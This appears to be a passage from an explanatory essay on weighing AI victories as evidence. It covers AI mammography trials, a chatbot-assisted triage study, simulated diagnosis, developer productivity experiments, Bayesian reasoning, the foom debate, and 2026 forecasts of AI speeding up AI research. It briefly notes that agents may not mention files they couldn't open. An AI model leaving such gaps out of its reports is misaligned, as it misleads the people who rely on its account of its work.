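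Screening also picks up tumours that would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are often dangerous, because they grow fast or went unnoticed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women.

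ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction. But a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial had set out to test whether reading with AI lets through appreciably more cancers than standard reading does, and it found that it doesn't.

According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, both groups had the same specificity of 98.5%, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Standard screening found 73.8% of the cancers that came to light in its group, and screening with AI found 80.5%. Detection improved, but the percentages make the program look slightly better than it is. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found in the next screening round, perhaps at a later stage,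 and some might never have made anyone ill. Researchers will need longer follow-up to tell these cases apart and to measure any effect on deaths.

MASAI supports the claim about decisions, because radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. It also supports part of the claim about outcomes. Women got care that was at least about as safe with a little over half the reading, which matters a good deal in a country short of breast radiologists. The program had a narrow task, and the hospitals had changed the work around it so that its output reduced the time spent reading scans.

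### A chatbot and a worried patient

People can also consult language models at home, without a doctor. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 British adults and ten invented medical scenarios. In one scenario, the participant played a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

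When the models got the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People with a chatbot did so no more than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one.

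The conversations show where correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of chats, partly because people left out information. Of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Even when the models mentioned the right condition, people often didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat on average, of which 34% were right. People listed 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models were also partly at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

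Tests without human users would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. It also struggled with different scenarios than people did.

The study is strong evidence that accuracy on stored cases didn't lead to better decisions with these models. It doesn't show how the models affect health outcomes, because nobody in it was ill. The data are also old for this field. They date from August to October 2024, and a newer model may be better at asking about what the user has left out. Only another test with real people could show how much that helps.

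### Simulated patients and real ones

Microsoft has tested whether AI can ask the right questions, using simulated consultations rather than real patients. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the consultations from 304 case reports in the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the patient's doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, since "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies found none that gave the diagnosis away.

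Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests to distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

Microsoft published new results in the journal Science in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On the journal's very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) adds in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians without references got only 22% of the hard cases right, so textbooks and a search engine raised their score by 14 percentage points.

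박 also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or whole teams, not to generalists. That makes 36% a poor estimate of what a patient with a rare disease would get at a good hospital. The objection matters less for the emergency cases, where the lead is smaller but still large. Published case reports may also have been in the model's training data, and for the 2025 version Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases to check for this.

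These results measure accuracy on stored cases, though the test is much more demanding than a multiple-choice exam. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and has the whole case file, whereas a real patient may forget an important symptom, as participants in the chatbot study did. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. According to 박, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

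Another study in Science used records from a real emergency department. According to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, consistently outperformed physicians, including on these cases. The summary still recommends using such models only to assist doctors until the models have been tested on patients as they come in.

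A study from Kenya comes closer to that. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics, where some clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o and others did not. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant. Some of that reduction may reflect better note-taking, since the reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Several of the researchers also worked for OpenAI or the clinics. When staff later contacted the patients, 3.8% of those in the assistant group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is therefore evidence that the assistant improved clinicians' decisions, but it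 doesn't settle whether patients did better as a result. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so even a valuable assistant's effect on recovery would be hard to detect.

### Programmers with AI

The same stages apply outside medicine. By early 2025, language models could solve many standard programming problems, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether they helped experts at work. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

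The 19% figure, which people still cite, describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less among the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

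Becker and colleagues consider even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks, and one described avoiding any that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore left out the work on which AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR concluded in a February 2026 progress report that newer models do speed developers up materially.

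Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less dependable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be honest, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own employees, who know how badly the developers in 2025 misjudged AI's effect on their own work, reported the smallest gains.

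In its latest experiment, METR gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned which AI model each person used. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models now make people faster on at least one kind of task. Because nobody worked without AI, the experiment can't update the 19% figure.

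Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the group's standard for staff when working alone.

Faster programmers don't automatically produce more software, either. Suppose writing code takes four days of a ten-day project. Writing it twice as fast saves two days, but the project takes as long as before if colleagues need two more days to review the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a similar pattern in records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share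 of the code for changes.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar decline in a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than developers without them. More programs reached the app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Downloads are a crude measure of benefit, since a program that saves one company a lot of trouble may never appear in an app store. But 30% more releases is a substantial gain, and firms that learn to review code faster may get more out of tools they already have.

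## How far one victory should change a belief

When a developer announces a new victory, nobody has yet studied the winning system in clinics or offices, so people have to guess what else it can do. They may expect too much, as Watson's customers did, or too little, like the forecasters who doubted that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. Probability theory shows which facts about a victory should matter most to that guess, though it can't supply the right answer.

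### Prepared and unprepared tests

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It works on odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system can handle a neighbouring task. The system then wins a famous contest. If its developers spent years aiming at that contest, a narrow system would also win often, say 60% of the time against 90% for a broad one. The win therefore multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 4 and raises the probability to about 27%.

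Now suppose nobody prepared for the test. A broad system still passes 90% of the time, but a narrow one only 10%. The ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the belief rises to 69%.

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often narrow systems win contests. Other starting beliefs and ratios give these results:

| Belief beforehand | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
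| 5% | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The starting belief matters as much as the ratio. A sceptic who starts at 5% and sees the strong evidence ends up at 32%, barely above where someone who starts at 20% ends up after seeing the weak evidence. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a victory is and still reach different conclusions about the system.

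With the same figures, a loss in the prepared contest would be more informative than a win. A broad system loses 10% of the time and a narrow one 40%, so a loss divides the odds that the system is broad by four, and the belief falls from 20% to 6%.

Outsiders often don't know how much a developer prepared. If they think preparation is as likely as not, a narrow system's chance of passing is the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%. The ratio is then about 2.6, which raises the belief to 39%. A developer who disclosed what the system had trained on could greatly change a well-informed reader's belief in either direction.

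Selective announcements weaken the evidence more. Suppose a company tries its system on ten tests that nobody prepared it for and announces only a success. A narrow system with an independent 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least one, and a broad system almost certainly will. A broad system is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely as a narrow one to produce a success to announce, compared with 9 times as likely to pass a single test. Readers who don't know about the other nine tests can't tell that the evidence is this weak.

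The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from models whose developers had no chance to train them for it. Once a test is famous, developers can train models on similar puzzles, so a later, higher score may be weaker evidence of broad ability than an earlier, lower one.

How much a victory can change a belief also depends on how surprising it was. Evidence can multiply the probability of a claim by at most 1 divided by the probability that the evidence had beforehand. On 8 March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's first game with Lee Sedol, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open gave the program about a 65% chance of winning. For them, the win could multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1.54, raising a 20% belief to no more than 31%. Much of the surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's less publicized win over Fan Hui.

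### What a clean record proves

A long record without failures seems like good evidence of robustness. If a system fails in a share p of random trials, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials bring it down to 0.1%. (This version allows 5% for luck on one side, while the intervals for matches allowed 2.5% at each end.)

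The bound holds only for trials of the same kind. Suppose a Go program plays perfectly except in one rare type of position, where it loses 97% of the time. Ordinary opponents reach that position once in a million games. A tester would have a 0.03% chance of seeing it in 300 games and would need about three million games for a 95% chance. An opponent who knows how to force that position in every game will beat the program 97% of the time. The overall failure rate is the share of games that reach the position multiplied by the chance of losing there, and this opponent raises that share from one in a million to 100%.

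Heavy use can expose a rare fault without any opponent. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a fault that occurs once in a million requests would appear about 100 times a day.

The clean record is very weak evidence that the program has no fault of this kind. A program without the fault is certain to get through 300 games cleanly, and a program with it does so 99.97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the program had no such fault should now raise that to 20.005%.

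A failed attack can be much stronger evidence. If a trained attacker would find a fault 90% of the time if one existed, an unsuccessful attack raises the same belief from 20% to 71%. If the attacker would find it only 10% of the time, the failure raises the belief to just 22%. It is hard to know how likely an attacker was to find a fault.

### Eight victories and what followed

The histories of earlier winners help us choose starting beliefs. The table briefly answers five questions about each winner. "Untested" means there is no good evidence either way.

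| Victory | Did the result hold under other conditions? | Did it withstand a searching opponent? | Did the system transfer? | Did the method transfer? | Did use bring benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | untested | untested | no | hardly | none shown |
| Watson | untested | untested | to other quizzes, poorly to patients | little | none shown in cancer care |
| ImageNet programs | mostly, with lower scores | no | little | yes, to medical images | yes, in breast screening |
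| AlphaGo | yes | untested, but KataGo did not | untried | yes | yes, through later systems |
| OpenAI Five | untested at the full game | mostly, but nobody trained an attacker | untried | yes, to a robot hand and chatbots | indirectly |
| AlphaStar | mostly | partly | untried | no clear case | none shown |
| AlphaFold 2 | mostly | untested, but AlphaFold 3 did not | yes | partly, to drug binding | yes in research, no approved drug |
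| Mathematics models, 2025–26 | yes, on new problems | no, for language models up to 2025 | yes, unevenly | too early | partly, for programmers |

No winner clearly passed the second question. AlphaFold and the mathematics models did best on the third. AlphaFold's contest had tested the task biologists wanted done, and the mathematics models had broad training before they won anything. Methods were applied to new problems more often than the systems themselves were. A reader who hears of a new specialised winner therefore has some reason to expect, initially, that its method is more likely than the program itself to work elsewhere.

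Turning these answers into percentages would be a mistake, because the eight cases are not a random sample. Watson is famous partly because it disappointed people, and AlphaFold partly because it did so well. Suppose 10 of 100 winners led to great successes, 20 to great failures and 70 to modest results. If writers covered every great success and failure but only one modest case in ten, readers would hear about 37 winners. Successes would make up 27% of these instead of 10%, failures 54% instead of 20%, and modest results 19% instead of 70%. Optimists and pessimists would both find plenty of examples, even though most winners led to modest results.

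The cases aren't independent either. DeepMind produced three of the eight, so its money and staff may explain some of the success that seems to come from a method. People have also had more time to find uses for older methods. In 2017, the entry for practical benefit in AlphaGo's row would have been "no", and the last row may change just as much.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson drew very different conclusions from the same facts about one program. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it would outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come from many companies that each contributed specialised parts and knowledge.

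AlphaGo Zero had just become the strongest Go program, with a simpler design and no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) gave three reasons to count this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program played better after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, though on Hanson's account such knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid gains. One laboratory had pulled ahead without a market of suppliers. And Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human play in about two years, without improving their own design.

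Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and he admitted losing money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. He had interpreted the program too quickly earlier. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written after two games against Lee, suggested that truly superhuman play might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. Yudkowsky then added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game four had at least partly invalidated the post.

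Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which also beat people at particular tasks in many fields. He had never claimed that all such tools had been found, so finding another was hardly evidence against his view. He had claimed that doing most of the world's work would take complicated combinations of tools, and he argued that one program built mainly from one tool couldn't refute that. In an earlier post about Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements and that big ones are rare.

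Hanson in effect put the likelihood ratio close to 1, which seems slightly too low. He expected stronger systems to need more detail, but DeepMind had made a stronger one by removing detail, a result that is more probable if Yudkowsky was right about simple designs. Still, the ratio can't have been large, because Go has exact rules and a clear score, and both men expected simple methods to work in some domains like that.

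Hanson and Yudkowsky would have accepted different things as strong evidence. Hanson would have looked at how complex the most capable broad systems actually were, once any existed. Yudkowsky thought his opponents would now have to assume that the real world contains knowledge that people gathered over centuries and that machines can't absorb quickly. He wanted to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

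Language models have since provided much of the evidence that both Hanson and Yudkowsky asked for. They use a fairly simple design, absorb a great deal of human knowledge in months and work across a wide range of tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. Yudkowsky has written that he was surprised by how little complexity such systems needed, and that they might pass human level without the self-improvement he had thought necessary.

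Hanson has been more accurate about who would pull ahead. By late 2026 at least three companies had models of similar overall ability, and no single system had outgrown the rest of the world. Language models also depend on accumulated human writing, so AlphaGo Zero's most striking feature, that it learned without human data, was a poor guide to how systems with broad abilities would arise.

### General methods and slow effects

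Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training that AlphaGo used), based his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* on 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision, rather than on any one victory. In each field, he wrote, researchers built human knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but methods that gain from more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. On this view, a repeated pattern is strong evidence. One more win by a general method adds a little support, but a lasting win by hand-built knowledge while computing kept getting cheaper would count against his claim.

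Sutton's expectation has held up well in games, where AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had learned from people, and broadly in language. But his lesson is hard to refute, since a general method that hasn't won yet may just need more computing. He also chose his examples from fields where general methods had already won. Some later systems fit the lesson only partly. AlphaProof went back to learning from human proofs, and Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models may not be a clean example, because they rely on human writing as well as huge amounts of computing.

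The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the most cautious of these views. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, since they compare AI to electricity.

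On this account, a victory is evidence about methods, and people are wrong to treat it as evidence about applications. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the bar exam as an example, arguing that GPT-4's score shows "remarkably little" about its ability to practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test.

Evidence from use would change their views more. Narayanan has said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two also helped write a paper that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Agents have improved enormously since the essay appeared, but people still can't leave a model to work unsupervised if it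 doesn't mention the files it couldn't open.

Software engineering was a fairly direct test of the slow view. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. He writes that many companies have now basically reached that level of automation, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. The records from 718 firms are consistent with his account, showing more code but no significant rise in finished work. Narayanan adds that AI research may not follow the same pattern.

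The slow view fits almost any result, so no single result can support it much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe their core thesis as a very weak claim, that a long causal chain lies between a more capable system and its effects on society. The forecast that these effects will take decades is bolder, but it will take years to test. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also says that the framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, makes the future unlike the past.

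### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that exception is about to happen. In 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its later *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

Its members have graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 "eerily accurate" but say that his social predictions were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which he conceded.

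Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecasts in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November they changed them a great deal, mainly because of an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, not because of an AI victory. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

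Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4%. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given even odds of it by 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

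Such evidence bears much more directly on the question than a contest does, because METR tried to measure the speed of AI research. AlphaGo's win bore on the future of that research only through a series of guesses about what else its method could do. A 1.7-times speedup would support a strong conclusion if it were real, but that figure is uncertain, whereas a victory is certain and supports only a weak conclusion.

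The uncertainty is large. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has been strongest.

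A surprising measurement should raise belief in what it found, but also some suspicion of the measurement itself. Suppose the starting belief is 4%, the probability that the most aggressive model allowed. If METR's methods would produce such a figure 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it isn't, the figure is four times as likely if true, and the belief rises only to 14%. If they would produce it wrongly just 5% of the time, it is 16 times as likely if true, and the belief rises to 40%. Nobody knows the real error rates. Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, including trends in how much work Anthropic has automated, and most of their simple projections put the arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these projections use data from the same company or rely on employees' own estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

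Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's 80% share. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models doesn't explain the speed-up, but researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share falls below half.

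In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) raises a different objection to the forecasts. He compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time people need for it. Projections from METR's test tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than test tasks, and even a large gap is compatible with fast improvement. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is stronger evidence against them.

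The same report can also change two beliefs by different amounts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second belief also requires each improvement in AI to bring enough further improvement to keep progress speeding up, even without more computing power.

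The forecasts for 2027 are at least easy to check. Suppose a reader finds the fast and slow views equally credible, and the fast view gives a 60% chance of AI that can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, while the slow view gives 5%. If such AI arrives by then, an outcome 12 times as likely under the fast view, the reader should give that view a 92% chance of being right. If it doesn't, that chance should fall to 30%, which is a substantial drop but doesn't settle the question.
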